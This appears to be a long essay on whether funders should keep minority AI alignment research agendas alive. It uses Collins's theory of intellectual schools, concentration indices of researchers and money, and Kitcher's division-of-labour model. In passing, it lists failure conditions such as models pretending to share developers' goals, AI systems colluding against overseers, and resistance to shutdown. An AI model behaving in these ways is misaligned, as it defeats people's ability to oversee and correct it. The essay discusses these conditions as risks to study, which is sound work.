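# Whether Funders Should Deliberately Sustain Minority Alignment Research Agendas

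## The question funders face and the theory behind it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Philanthropies, governments and AI companies fund it, and its researchers have concentrated on a few approaches. Smaller approaches, some with only three or four people, struggle to find staff, readers and grants. Whether funders should sustain these smaller approaches or let them end is an open question.

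The question is clearest when a grantmaker has money for one more team and two good applications. The first comes from a group working on a leading approach. Its methods run on current models, other groups can check and reuse its results, and the grantmaker thinks it is more likely to succeed. The second comes from a small rival whose work would matter most if the leading approach failed. The Alignment Project, a global fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025, gives researchers up to £1 million. That sum would add one team to a large approach, but it could probably employ everyone in a three-person approach for several years, so a single grantmaker can decide whether such an approach continues.

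### Agendas and hedges

An agenda is a line of research with its own view of the problem, its own methods and a group that pursues it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of the field, lists about seventy entries of very unequal size. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on the biggest, "iterative alignment", which means nudging a trained language model towards the behaviour its developers want by optimising its outputs. Another 100 to 200 work on reverse engineering, which tries to break a neural network into parts and work out what each part computes. Between one and ten people work on natural abstractions, a theory of how a mind or a model forms concepts and whether one system's concepts translate into another's. Three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of agents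 that covers both humans and the AI systems they would want.

These numbers are rough. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* says that its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and a reader from one of the listed groups complained that three titles under the group's name matched no real paper. The review also acknowledges that it uses "agenda" loosely, for work with similar methods or similar aims, or for a circle of people who keep working together. Iterative alignment, for example, has no leader, and its researchers hardly think of themselves as a school.

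A minority agenda is one with a small share of the field's researchers and money, whatever its merit. Natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda are examples. An agenda may be small because it is new, hard to explain, or judged wrong by most people who looked at it.

A funder hedges when it supports an agenda it thinks less likely to succeed, in case its favoured one fails. The case for hedging is that every agenda rests on assumptions that may be wrong. According to Arb Research, iterative alignment assumes, among other things, that making a model behave well is easier than making it capable, and that training does not produce a system with hidden goals of its own. Much interpretability work (the study of what goes on inside a model) assumes that future AI will still run as linear algebra on graphics chips. Researchers on High-Actuation Spaces, an agenda that Arb Research lists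 with at most ten people, doubt this. They argue that if later systems ran on something closer to brain tissue, today's tools for reading and steering a model's internal states would not transfer, and they are looking for a way to describe a system's goals that does not depend on the hardware.

That makes High-Actuation Spaces a candidate hedge for interpretability, because it could survive the event that would cause the larger agenda to fail. Whether it is a good hedge also depends on how likely that event is, how likely the small agenda is to succeed if it happens, and whether the team can reach critical mass, the number of people an agenda needs before added effort yields good results. The philosopher Philip Kitcher built a formal model of the trade-off between the first two factors.

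### Collins on why fields keep few positions

The American sociologist Randall Collins gives a reason to doubt that researchers will keep enough rival positions going without funders' help. In *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, Collins (2002) summarises a theory that he drew from a comparative history of philosophers in the West and in Asia. He treats every field, discipline or specialty as an attention space, with limited room for positions that others notice and argue with. People win attention by opening topics that others can dispute, and those who merely settle a question get less of it. A position therefore needs opponents, and Collins finds that a field stagnates when one position dominates it.

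The number of competing positions also has an upper limit. Collins writes that important thinkers appear at least in pairs, and that more typically three or more recognisably different positions compete, but rarely as many as six. He calls this the "law of small numbers". In his 1998 book *The Sociology of Philosophies* he put the number of schools that reproduce themselves for more than a generation or two at three to six.

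When a field has more positions than that, some of them die out, and Collins attributes this to recruitment. Schools of philosophy continue through chains of teachers and pupils. At some point, young scholars must judge whether they can win one of the few visible places. Those who think they can't may leave, or they may attach themselves to a prominent position as specialists who apply it or commentators who explain it. Either way, the crowded-out school gets no successors. Morale reinforces this, because people who get attention work harder and grow confident, while those who get none lose energy and fade. Merit plays a smaller part than one might hope. Collins thinks intellectual communities often produce more good ideas than they have places for, and he says the field "could just as well have been built upon" the ideas of its secondary figures.

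Collins's main example is Arthur Schopenhauer, who had good reason to expect an audience when he lectured in Berlin in 1820. He had studied under Fichte and had good sponsors in Goethe's circle. But Hegel was lecturing at the same university, just as people were coming to see him as the culmination of German Idealism, and other Idealists had taken the remaining places. Readers took Schopenhauer's philosophy of the will for another variant of Fichte and ignored it. In the 1850s and 1860s opinion turned against Hegel and Schelling, places opened, and Schopenhauer got one of them, with Wagner and Nietzsche among his followers. Collins stresses that Schopenhauer was lucky to live long enough for the next generation to discover him, and that most thinkers in his position never rise above a secondary reputation.

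Collins's theory accounts for money indirectly, through the "material base", his term for whatever lets intellectuals make a living from their arguments, such as universities, monasteries, princely courts or the market for books. A new base creates new positions. The school that takes them soon splits, because it has more positions to fill and its members need to distinguish themselves from one another. The reform that created the German research university around 1800 brought the Idealists to power, and they promptly divided into the rival camps of Fichte, Schelling, Hegel and others. Sartre's circle became the centre of French intellectual life after the Second World War, then broke up as Sartre, Merleau-Ponty and Camus quarrelled.

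Schools that are losing their base of support merge instead. When Buddhist monastic universities in medieval India lost their economic and political support, Buddhist thinkers combined formerly hostile schools into one synthesis. In the early seventeenth century, as the new philosophers were pushing scholasticism aside, Francisco Suárez combined the doctrines of the Thomists and Scotists, who had been rivals for centuries.

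Collins finds that a school with a secure base can withstand any level of criticism without giving up its basic framework. In the late Middle Ages, Thomists, Scotists and nominalists each controlled their own universities and kept opponents out of the professorial chairs, and none of them took the others' objections seriously. Invention was greatest when several rival networks met in one or a few centres, as in Socrates' Athens.

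### What follows for a grant

Collins does not discuss grants for AI research, so what follows is an inference from his theory. Suppose funders put new money into a field where one school is much larger than the rest. People trained by that school will fill most of the new posts, since they are most of the available people. They will develop variants of its ideas because they need to distinguish themselves from their teachers and from each other. The field will then have more researchers and livelier disputes, but the people disputing will share a framework, and rivals outside it will be no stronger than before. Those rivals may be weaker if the variants use up the remaining attention, as the Idealists' variants did in 1820. On this reading, funders cannot count on extra money for the leading agenda to produce variety.

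Alignment research today fits the inference loosely. Arb Research divides interpretability, one of the field's larger areas, into more than a dozen entries. That could be a strong position splitting, or researchers in the area could simply have found more to do. Arb Research also admits that its division of the area is not conceptually clean.

There are two complications. Variants can be useful hedges if they differ on the assumption that turns out to be false, and the Idealists did disagree about things that mattered. A funder whose criteria differ from everyone else's is also, in Collins's terms, a small material base of its own, which might open places that the existing money does not. The organisers of The Alignment Project seem to intend something like this, as they say they deliberately chose research areas they think the AI safety community underrates.

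### How far the theory carries

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books observed that Collins means his theory to apply to all intellectual disciplines, although the book is mostly a history of philosophy. He is more careful in the 2002 essay, where he says that the law of small numbers still matters in philosophy, the social sciences and the humanities, and sets aside the question of how far the natural sciences have reached consensus. Later he describes the natural sciences and mathematics as "rapid-discovery science", in which researchers quickly settle the last controversy and build the next round of discoveries on the result.

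In a rapid-discovery science, an agenda that has lost its followers has usually been refuted by evidence, so a grant to revive it would usually fund a refuted idea. Only part of alignment works this way. A team that claims to have made a model more honest can test the claim now, and other teams can repeat the test. Agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of goals, agency and reasoning, mostly has no such test, because the systems it is meant for do not exist yet. Mathematicians can check a proof, but the proof does not show whether the theorem describes a future AI system. Collins's theory therefore applies best to the agendas that grantmakers find hardest to judge, and it gives little reason to protect an agenda that has failed a fair experiment.

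Collins's count of schools also has problems. Fuller (2000), in *In Search of an Alternative Sociology of Philosophy*, objects that Collins took his main data too uncritically from professional histories of philosophy written in the twentieth century. These histories give the profession's official account of itself. They also have room for only so many schools, so part of the regularity Collins found may come from the habits of textbook writers.

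It is also unclear what counts as a separate position in Collins's theory. One catalogue lists some seventy agendas, which appears to violate his limit of six. Collins could reply that many of them are specialties with their own attention spaces, or variants of a few underlying positions, and he may be right. But if analysts can choose the unit after seeing the number, they cannot use the theory to predict how many agendas the field will support. Funders can more safely rely on his mechanism, in which a position loses recruits for reasons other than merit, than on his number.

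### Two answers

The first answer is to sustain a few rival agendas. Nobody yet knows which approach to alignment will hold up as AI systems become more capable. If the favoured one fails, people will want a team that has already spent years on a different view of the problem, and they will not be able to assemble one quickly. Interest from the field will not keep such a team together in the meantime, and funding one costs little compared with what the leading agendas receive. OpenAI, which puts much of its own effort into scalable methods, makes a version of this argument. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project, calls for "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" outside the companies in case "today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". A company's account of its own gift is not neutral evidence,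 but here OpenAI concedes that its main line of work might fail.

The second answer is to let weaker agendas die. Good researchers are scarce, and each one whom a grant keeps in an unpromising agenda is unavailable to a promising one. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, makes the case against theory-heavy work, specifically the attempt by Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, to solve alignment with mathematical arguments about neural networks. It argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and that alignment will probably go the same way. Whether the approach that made models capable will also make them safe is open to dispute, but it has a strong record. On this view, a small agenda's trouble in recruiting is evidence against it, since the people who turned it down had often looked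 at it closely. A subsidy would hide that evidence, and Collins's own finding about schools with secure funds suggests that the agenda's members might never concede. Letting an agenda go also doesn't have to mean losing its ideas. If the leading approaches fail, researchers can go back to the published work, as German readers went back to Schopenhauer after thirty years, provided that they have the time.

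## Measuring how concentrated alignment research and its money are

Both answers take it for granted that researchers and money are gathering around fewer agendas. A grantmaker can test this by writing down the share of the field that each agenda holds, doing the same a year or two later with the same list of agendas, and checking whether the shares have become more unequal. To compare the two years with a single number, economists who study markets use the sum of squared shares, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

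H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first agenda's share, s₂ the second's, and so on, as fractions that add up to 1. If one agenda had all the researchers, H would be 1. If ten agendas had a tenth each, H would be 10 × 0.01 = 0.10. The reciprocal, 1/H, is easier to picture because it is the number of equal-sized agendas that would give the same index.

Squaring the shares gives large agendas disproportionate weight. An agenda with 70% of the field adds 0.49 to the index, while one with 1% adds 0.0001. The index therefore tracks the largest agendas but hardly changes when a three-person agenda closes.

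### Researchers

Arb Research's catalogue lists more than 500 people working on iterative alignment and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. The next largest entries include safeguards, the filters and monitors that companies put around a deployed model, with at least 100 people. Another 50 to 150 work on using AI-written examples as training data, and 50 to 100 work on sparse coding, which tries to split a model's internal activity into separate features that a person can recognise. Among the smallest entries, four people work on the human inductive biases agenda, which looks for what human and machine learning have in common. One to five work on brainlike-AGI safety, in which Steve Byrnes tries to find out how the brain produces social instincts so that developers can build something similar into AI.

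We can calculate a rough index from these estimates. Three parts of the catalogue (on models' behaviour, on interpretability, and on designs with assurances about their outputs) contain 34 entries with a staff estimate. If we take the middle of each range, and 500 and 100 for the two entries that have only a lower bound, the total is about 1,835 people. Iterative alignment has 27% of them, and H is 0.10, the same as for ten agendas of equal size.

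That looks fairly diverse, but the result depends on what counts as one agenda:

| Grouping of the 34 entries | H | 1/H |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry separate, iterative alignment left out | 0.05 | 21 |
| Every entry separate | 0.10 | 10 |
| All interpretability entries as one agenda | 0.21 | 5 |
| Each of the three parts as one agenda | 0.50 | 2 |

A funder who wants a hedge should group agendas that would fail for the same reason, and the catalogue's headings are only a first guess at those groups. The staff ranges add more uncertainty. If every entry is counted separately, H is 0.20 using the low end of each range and 0.07 using the high end.

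Arb Research also lists the same people under several entries. For example, it names the same ten people and gives the same estimate of 30 to 60 for both "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability", so the total of 1,835 very probably includes some researchers twice.

Counting staff by employer gives a much smaller field. By rough estimates, the 68 organisations active in technical AI safety in September 2025 had about 620 full-time people, up from about 300 in 2022. These estimates include 15 people at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, so they must leave out most of the engineers whom Arb Research counts under iterative alignment, who tune a model's behaviour after its main training. They also leave out academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. On this count, organisations devoted to agent foundations had about eight people in 2025. The Machine Intelligence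 Research Institute's technical team, which closed in 2024, had about ten, more than all the other agent foundations organisations together.

Counting papers changes the order again. Arb Research lists 44 outputs under sparse coding and 43 under the six headings that make up iterative alignment, although iterative alignment has at least five times the staff. The most likely reason is that teams working on commercial products publish less. Human inductive biases and brainlike-AGI safety have six outputs each, so they look less marginal when measured by papers than by staff.

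### Change since 2023

None of these figures shows a trend, because a funder would need the same measurement in several years to see one. The annual catalogues don't provide that. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* (2025), which documents how Arb Research built the catalogue, gives about 800 links for 2025, about 300 for 2024 and 200 for 2023. It also estimates that the field grows around 20% a year. At that rate 300 links would have become 360, so most of the increase must come from a wider search. In 2025 the compilers searched arXiv systematically for papers on alignment and collected more than 3,000 candidate links.

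They also changed the categories. The top-level division, which used to separate work on controlling models from work on understanding them, now separates black-box methods from methods that examine a model's internals. Agendas in the 2025 edition are "less charisma-based and more about solution type", so a small school with a well-known leader can be absorbed into a broader heading even if no one has left the school. Work on better training data, on written specifications of how a model should behave and on systems of several AIs got their own sections for the first time. An index calculated for 2024 would differ from one for 2025 for these reasons alone.

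The catalogue's "graveyard" looks like a more direct test, since it lists agendas known to be inactive. A separate list covers groups that are still active but published nothing that year, and the compilers checked most agendas with the people involved. But a death rate also requires a stable count of the agendas that were active at the start of the year. Merging or splitting entries would distort that count, because it changes the number of entries without anyone starting or stopping work.

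A funder could use existing material to check whether alignment research is becoming more concentrated. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety has published its code and candidate links, so a research assistant could take the roughly seventy agendas of 2025, run the same searches on 2023 and 2024, and sort the results under the same headings. Until someone does this, the data support the claim that researchers are unevenly spread across agendas, but don't show whether the distribution is becoming more uneven.

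Growth in the field makes shares harder to interpret. If the field grows by 20% a year and a three-person agenda stays at three people, its share falls by 42% in three years, although it can do as much research as before. A funder who tracks only shares would see this as a decline.

### Money

Arb Research did not collect public funding figures for 2025, and no other public source gives money by agenda year by year. What exists is money by funder. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a platform on which donors fund projects in public, lists thirteen funders, with amounts for 2025 and expectations for 2026. The version of 1 November 2026 gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

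| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 45 | 2.4% |
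| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **566** | | **1,852** | |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In 2025 its squared share was 0.722² = 0.522. The other seven funders with a figure added 0.019 together, so H was 0.54, equivalent to fewer than two equal-sized funders. For 2026 its squared share is 0.292 and the other twelve funders add 0.038, so H is 0.33, equivalent to about three equal-sized funders.

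On these figures, the money is becoming less concentrated. Coefficient Giving more than doubles its giving, but the combined total from all other funders grows faster, from $157 million to $852 million. The largest addition is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) says that the other big funders had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. The November version adds two funders, Astralis and the German GTR fund. Astralis was already giving before 2026, so part of the apparent spread comes from a more complete list.

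### How far to trust the funding figures

The figures in the 2026 column are forecasts, and some are weak. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, its programme on AI risks, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November. H for 2026 rises to 0.36 if the foundation gives $130 million and to 0.42 if it gives nothing. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, published a target of $200 million on a page it has since removed. The July copy gives about $350 million for the same year, an estimate made by doubling the growth of a running total on Longview's website.

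Coefficient Giving's two figures are not on the same basis either. The $409 million for 2025 comes from its public grants database, while the $1 billion for 2026 is what it plans to allocate to catastrophic risks, a category broader than AI. If a quarter of that went to other risks, its share would be 47% and H would be 0.27. The 2025 figure is too low because the database is incomplete. Coefficient Giving has said that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, but the database shows only $324 million for its whole main AI fund. The database also omits a $160 million grant announced in July 2026. Coefficient Giving's share in 2025 was therefore probably above 72%, and the fall since then may be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

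Some money is also listed under the wrong funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began as the vehicle of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but Moskovitz supplies $29 million of the $63 million the fund recommended in its main 2026 round. He also tentatively pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors share a panel of evaluators. If we move those sums to Coefficient Giving's row, its share becomes 56% and H becomes 0.35. The same dollar can also appear in two rows. For example, Coefficient Giving granted $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and now makes its own grants. The sums counted twice are small, so correcting for them would not change the results much.

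The more serious problem for this question is that Manifund's definition of AI safety is much wider than alignment. Macroscopic's $100 million covers all its focus areas, including animal welfare. Astralis funds governance work in Europe and Asia, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme includes defence against biological and cyber attacks. Nobody has published how much of the $566 million went to alignment research, let alone to each agenda. Since August 2026, Manifund has run Trace, a database of more than 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion. A funder could sort these grants by agenda to get the breakdown that the bulletin lacks.

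Neither figure includes AI companies' internal spending on alignment. Arb Research puts safety staff below 5% of employees at each of the five large companies it profiles, but gives no budget figures for them. If the companies had spent another $566 million internally in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share of the combined total would have been 36%. Both figures also omit most government money, including whatever the UK put into the Alignment Project's pool of more than £27 million.

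### Several names for one bet

A long list of agendas can also overstate how many different bets a field is making. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) covers a method in which trainers prompt a model to misbehave mildly, so that small lapses do not lead it to behave badly everywhere. The same review's *Inference-time* (2025) covers steering, which alters a model's internal representations or the probabilities of its next words while it runs, without changing the model itself. The techniques have little in common, but their listed assumptions are the same, word for word. For example, both assume that training produces no hidden goals, which is a premise of iterative alignment, and that a model would find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt.

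If training does produce hidden goals, both methods would fail for the same reason. Funding both would not protect a grantmaker against this correlated failure. However, the identical wording may only mean that the compilers copied one paragraph into every entry under iterative alignment. Researchers who use the two methods may disagree about the assumptions, so a grantmaker would have to ask them.

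The catalogue also groups agendas by the problem they are meant to solve. In Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), 24 agendas address the difficulty of specifying human values, and six address corrigibility, which means keeping an AI system willing to accept correction or shutdown when its goals give it reason to resist. By this measure, a field with seventy agendas can still have few on a particular problem, and a new agenda there may be worth more than a twenty-fifth on values. These counts don't measure how many people work on the six corrigibility agendas, and a single large team could outweigh several of them.

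### Funders and agendas can concentrate separately

A field can depend on one funder and still pursue many agendas. Arb Research's catalogue lists Coefficient Giving as a funder of at least fifteen entries, including sparse coding, emergent misalignment (the study of how training on one narrow bad behaviour spreads to others) and guaranteed-safe AI, which aims at mathematical assurances about what a system will do. Coefficient Giving also funded the catalogue. When one organisation funds this many agendas, the variety in the field depends on how widely it spreads its grants.

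Conversely, the largest agenda in the field, iterative alignment, has many independent funders because most of the AI industry supports it. The nonprofit FAR.AI received its new commitments from several funders, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). These three funders, which have separate rows in the table above, thus support the same organisation. Funders may also share advisers. The head of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, and the head of the Transformative AI Fund evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons.

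Small agendas often depend on funders that barely affect the index. Arb Research names only the Astera Institute as a funder of brainlike-AGI safety. For developmental interpretability, which studies how structures form inside a model during training, it names Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, many of them to individuals. It made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Removing it from the 2025 table raises H from 0.541 to 0.543.

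The amount of money available without an invitation matters more to small groups. Six of the listed funders take general applications: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. They account for 7.5% of the listed money in 2025 and 7.7% of what Manifund expects for 2026. Coefficient Giving also runs open calls, including one for founders of new AI safety organisations, so the true share is higher. But by this measure, little of the new money in 2026 is open to researchers whom the large funders have not already noticed, even though the number of large funders has grown.

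## Estimating how much a second agenda adds

A grantmaker who knows how unevenly researchers are spread across agendas still has to decide whether one more agenda is worth the money. If the agenda is meant as a hedge, that depends on how much it raises the chance that at least one approach to alignment works.

Hedging is a term from investing, where its purpose is slightly different. An investor who splits money equally between two companies earns the average of their returns, so if one share doubles and the other becomes worthless, the investor ends up with the original sum. The split makes a total loss less likely, but it also reduces the chance of doubling the money.

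If two groups work on a shared problem and one solves it, everyone can use the solution, and the other group's failure wastes only its time and salaries. A funder who wants the problem solved should therefore maximize the chance that at least one group succeeds, and can accept that most of its grants will fail.

A second successful agenda may add value even after the first has succeeded. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Michael Strevens gives the example of two cures for the same disease. If each cure helps some patients the other does not, having both is better than having one, though worth less than the two benefits added together. Alignment may be similar, because developers can apply several techniques to the same model. But going from no working technique to one would probably matter far more than going from one to two.

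### Two methods and a fixed number of researchers

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray pictures to rule out possible arrangements of bonds, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that a chemist working alone has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use them. "They are still working on the problem," Kitcher writes, because only model-building could have solved it. Each chemist chose reasonably, but the community would have done better if some of them had built models despite the lower odds.

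To find the best division of the chemists, Kitcher gives each method a return function, a formula for its chance of success with n people working on it. The simpler of his two versions is:

chance of success = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's ceiling, its chance of success with unlimited staff. It is below 1 because the idea behind the method may be wrong, which more people can't fix. The constant k measures how quickly extra people bring the method towards its ceiling. A method reaches half its ceiling with 0.69/k people, which is 14 if k is 0.05 and 69 if k is 0.01. Each person adds a little less than the one before.

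Suppose that n of the N chemists use X-rays, which have the ceiling p₁, and the rest build models, which have the ceiling p₂. Kitcher assumes that the two methods never both succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two. That sum is highest when one more chemist would add the same amount to either method:

p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N−n))

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the best number of chemists for X-rays:

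n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

If the ceilings are equal, the logarithms cancel and half the chemists should work on each method. If the ceiling is higher for X-rays, some chemists should move there from model-building, but fewer when k is large.

To see how this works with numbers, take 100 chemists, a ceiling of 0.3 for X-rays and a ceiling of 0.1 for models. These figures are invented. With k at 0.05, the formula starts from 50 and moves 11 people, so the best split is 61 to 39. Other splits do nearly as well:

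| On X-rays | On models | Chance X-rays succeed | Chance models succeed | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.298 | 0 | 0.298 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.297 | 0.039 | 0.336 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.295 | 0.063 | 0.358 |
| 61 | 39 | 0.286 | 0.086 | 0.372 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.275 | 0.092 | 0.367 |

Splitting the community raises its chance of success from about 0.30 to 0.37, because the hundredth person on X-rays adds only about 0.0001 to that chance. The first person to build models adds 0.0049, nearly fifty times as much. Ten model-builders achieve half of the possible gain. A funder who accepts these assumptions does not need to know the exact best split, and a hedge can be useful even when it is much smaller than the favoured method.

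If k is 0.01 instead, the formula gives 105 people for X-rays, more than there are, so all 100 should work on them. The chance of a solution is then 0.19. The hundredth chemist on X-rays adds 0.0011 to that chance, slightly more than the 0.0010 that the first model-builder would add. The best split also depends on the size of the community. With 200 chemists and the same k, it is 155 on X-rays and 45 on model-building. A field that was right to put everyone on one approach when it was small can therefore be wrong to do so after it has grown, even if nobody has changed their mind about the approaches.

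Kitcher's general condition is that some people should work on the less promising method if ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN, which means that its ceiling, p₂, has to be higher than p₁e^(−kN). In the example, that threshold is 0.2% when k is 0.05 and 11% when k is 0.01. These results hold for a curve that is steepest at the start. Kitcher also considers an S-shaped curve, in which a method returns little until enough people have joined it.

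### When the hedge fails along with the favourite

To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumed that the methods never both succeed, and he says he gets similar results without the assumption. For a funder, however, it is the most favourable assumption possible about a hedge, and it can hide the difference between a good hedge and a useless one.

Imagine 100 possible futures. The favoured agenda works in 30 of them and the hedge works in 10, and both have all the staff they need. The chance that at least one works is p₁ + p₂ minus the chance that both work, so the overlap between the 30 and the 10 decides how much the hedge adds:

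| How the two agendas are related | Futures in which only the hedge works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| They never succeed together | 10 | 0.40 |
| They are independent | 7 | 0.37 |
| The hedge works only when the favourite does | 0 | 0.30 |

The expected number of successes is 0.4 in every row, so someone who earned a fixed sum for each success would value every row equally. But a funder who needs one success should pay a lot for the hedge in the top row and nothing for the one in the bottom row.

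In the bottom row's case, hedging lowers the chance of a solution if it takes people from the favoured agenda. In the example with 100 chemists and k at 0.05, the 61 to 39 split gives a 0.372 chance of a solution if the methods never succeed together and 0.347 if they are independent. If model-building works only when X-rays do, the chance is 0.286, lower than the 0.298 the chemists would have had without hedging.

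A hedge can also add more than a more promising agenda. Suppose a variant of the favoured agenda works in 20 of the 100 futures, but the favourite also works in 17 of those. A small rival works in only 5 futures, and the favourite fails in 4 of them. The variant therefore adds 3 futures in which at least one agenda works, and the rival adds 4, although the variant is four times as likely to succeed.

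Grant reviewers usually estimate how likely a project is to work. When they consider a small agenda as a hedge, they should instead estimate how likely it is to work if the leading approach has failed. The two estimates can be very different. Some causes of failure, such as running out of time before powerful systems arrive, would make most agendas fail together, so reviewers who treat two agendas as independent will often overestimate the value of the hedge.

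### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) try to work out how much alignment techniques overlap in this way. They begin with defence in depth, the engineering practice of using several safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. In their example, a single technique with a 1% chance of failing leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. If all ten fail in the same circumstances, the risk is 10%, ten times that of the single technique.

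They then compare seven techniques with seven conditions that could defeat them. The most widely used technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs with high ratings. Dung and Mai judge that it may fail in five of the seven conditions:

- AI becomes so capable that people can no longer rate its work accurately.
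- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure code, sets off emergent misalignment.
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
- A model behaves well in training but draws the wrong lesson from it, and acts differently elsewhere.

The other two conditions are that companies find a technique too costly to use and that several AI systems collude against their overseers. Dung and Mai think neither threatens RLHF. Companies already use it because it makes their products better, and its raters are people, so a model has no AI rater to collude with.

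A funder who treats RLHF as the favoured approach can use their judgements to count how many of its five weaknesses each alternative shares:

| Technique | How it works | Weaknesses shared with RLHF | Weaknesses RLHF lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI rates the outputs, following written rules | 5 | Collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 5 | Collusion |
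| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 4 | Collusion, perhaps cost |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal patterns that correspond to ideas such as honesty | 2 | None |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results | 1 or 2 | Cost, perhaps collusion |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system that explains and answers questions but does not pursue goals | 0 or 1 | Cost, perhaps collusion |

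Some of the counts are ranges because Dung and Mai are not consistent. In their table, they mark iterated amplification as not susceptible to deception or collusion, but in their discussion they say that AIs working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both. They also mark the effect of very high capability on Scientist AI as unclear in the table but call it a weakness in the discussion.

The two techniques that share all five weaknesses are poor hedges against RLHF failing. Like RLHF, they adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a large body of text, and they rely on someone being able to judge its answers. Funding all three would therefore diversify a grantmaker's portfolio very little. Scientist AI and iterated amplification overlap least with RLHF, but Dung and Mai expect both to have drawbacks for companies. A Scientist AI would probably be much less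 capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task. Even if these techniques would work, they are weak hedges if companies won't use them.

Dung and Mai recommend that research often favour a technique that shares few weaknesses with the others over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They consider debate and representation engineering a promising pair because the two share only one weakness, the risk that a model generalises wrongly from its training. Debate could expose a model that pretends to be aligned, a case where representation engineering may fail.

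Dung and Mai based these judgements on reasoning about the techniques, not on experiments, and call them exploratory and highly uncertain. Each judgement is only that a condition brings a non-negligible chance of failure, so a probably fatal weakness counts the same as one that might cause trouble. Other researchers would dispute some of them. For example, Dung and Mai think that representation engineering will probably work on systems of any capability, while the High-Actuation Spaces researchers doubt that such tools would transfer to different hardware. A funder could ask several groups to fill in the same table independently and look at where they disagree.

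People who see the problem differently probably make different assumptions, so a difference in worldview is some evidence that a second agenda adds something. But it can mislead in both directions. RLHF and representation engineering both adjust ordinary language models after most of their training, yet on this analysis representation engineering avoids three of RLHF's five weaknesses. A team that proves theorems and a team that runs experiments have little in common, but both will fail if their results come too late or if companies ignore them.

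Dung and Mai also separate techniques that developers use together from techniques they keep in reserve. RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering fit together fairly easily. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its values in the same process, so they are harder to add to current training. A technique in reserve doesn't have to fit with the current method, because it would replace it. Their example is agents designed not to resist being shut down. Developers could switch to that design if resistance to shutdown became a serious problem in ordinary models, provided that someone had already worked it out.

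### Whether researchers hedge without help

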